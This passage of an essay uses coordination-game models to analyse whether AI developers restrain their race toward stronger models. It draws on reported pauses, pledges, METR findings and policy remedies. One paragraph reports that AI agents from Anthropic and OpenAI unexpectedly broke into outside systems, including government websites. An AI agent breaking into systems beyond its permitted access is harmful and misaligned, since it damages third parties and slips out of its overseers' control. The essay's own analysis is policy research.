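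Such policies resemble matching the lowest effort in the group, which is the best reply in the minimum-effort game. They make restraint less risky to adopt, because a developer that finds itself restraining alone can stop. But they also make restraint fragile, since one developer's lapse can lead all the others to lapse too, as in Crawford's model.

At the end of November, however, Anthropic raised its effort alone. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the company had delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving engineers to safety work. Smaller research projects continued. This looks more like the leadership Feri and colleagues saw in the laboratory than an error or a response to the current minimum.

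A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes the reactions. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and wanted common safety rules for the industry because cautious companies would otherwise lose out to reckless ones. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. In September, President Trump had already been sceptical of calls for a slowdown.

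The private cost of restraint, b, is hard to estimate from these events. In *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein found that the September pledges had unsettled some customers. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News. A broker recommended the shares the same day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it makes it unlikely that they expected a six-week delay to be very costly. One editor argued that a slower pace would help developers financially, since each new model costs more than the last.

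It is also hard to measure how much developers are holding back. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had given access to internal data and staff, concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was doing this work when Amodei made his first appeal. Support for a slowdown is therefore not the same as effort in the model's sense.

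Some failures of restraint were unintended. UA.News cites reports that AI agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI had unexpectedly broken into outside systems, including government websites. Askell and her co-authors had warned that companies could "defect without intending to" by failing to foresee the results of investing too little in safety. These incidents fit Carlsson and Ganslandt's model, in which players accidentally depart from their intended actions, better than they fit logit models, in which errors become rarer as the player's loss from them grows.

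Amodei claims in his second essay that good outcomes depend on everyone doing their job, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If this is true, the number of developers matters a great deal, because each one adds another chance of failure.

But developers' failures may not be independent. AI systems that share components can share weaknesses, and a mistake by a testing contractor that works for several developers could affect them all. If developers tend to fail together, group size matters less. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found only six papers on such collective failures across the two fields it compared.

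### What each account would recommend

If the condition on a/b describes developers well, the direct remedy is to reduce what they lose by holding back. Faster safety research would do this by shortening the time they have to hold back. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the safety threshold rose at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50 per cent, pacing would become possible at a yearly risk of 2 per cent instead of 5 per cent, and racing would stop being an equilibrium when that risk exceeded 4 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

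Another remedy is to reduce the number of developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AI with general human abilities, and to help it instead. If it kept that promise, n would fall by one.

Reducing errors is worthwhile in itself when an error can mean breaking into somebody's computers, but its effect on deliberate restraint is less certain. If a/b is below n and developers can adjust their restraint by small amounts, the logit model predicts that less noise leads to less restraint, because developers respond more sharply to incentives to reduce it. If they can choose from only a few levels of restraint, a low error rate can instead keep a group at a high level. This is an argument for rules with clearly separate steps. OpenAI's proposal has such steps, because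 a developer would have to demonstrate safeguards for one level of capability before moving to the next.

In Crawford's model, every round of disagreement lowers effort, and lowers it more in a large group, which suggests bringing developers' expectations closer together before anyone starts. A specific number may help more than a general appeal for caution. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. If all developers expected the same period, fewer would cut the wait short because they misjudged how long others would wait.

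Public commitments would also help developers who reason only one step ahead. If such a developer has nine rivals and assumes each is as likely to hold back as not, it should hold back only if c is below 0.002. A believable pledge from a rival would give it a better estimate of whether that rival will hold back.

Developers can lead by example or respond to a rival's conduct only if they can see what other developers are doing. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published a measure of how its models had improved during training, asked others to do the same and proposed using it to pace development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories calculate the measure differently, so their results are hard to compare. Outside evaluators such as METR can see more, but Anthropic removed much of METR's report before publication, partly because the details might have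 helped others go faster.

None of this would be enough if a developer could gain more by abandoning joint restraint than by keeping to it. Someone would then have to reduce the gain h, for example through penalties or liability. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that bad publicity can partly serve as such a penalty in an evolutionary model, but not when the information is unreliable or safety is too expensive. Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply. A law may also be necessary because an agreement among competitors to slow down could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

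It is also unclear whom such measures should target. Helping the least careful developer might be the most efficient way to raise the minimum, but it could also reward carelessness. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies with the most powerful models or close to them, and he leaves regulators to draw that line. Their decision would not settle the value of n, which depends on how many developers actually affect the risk.
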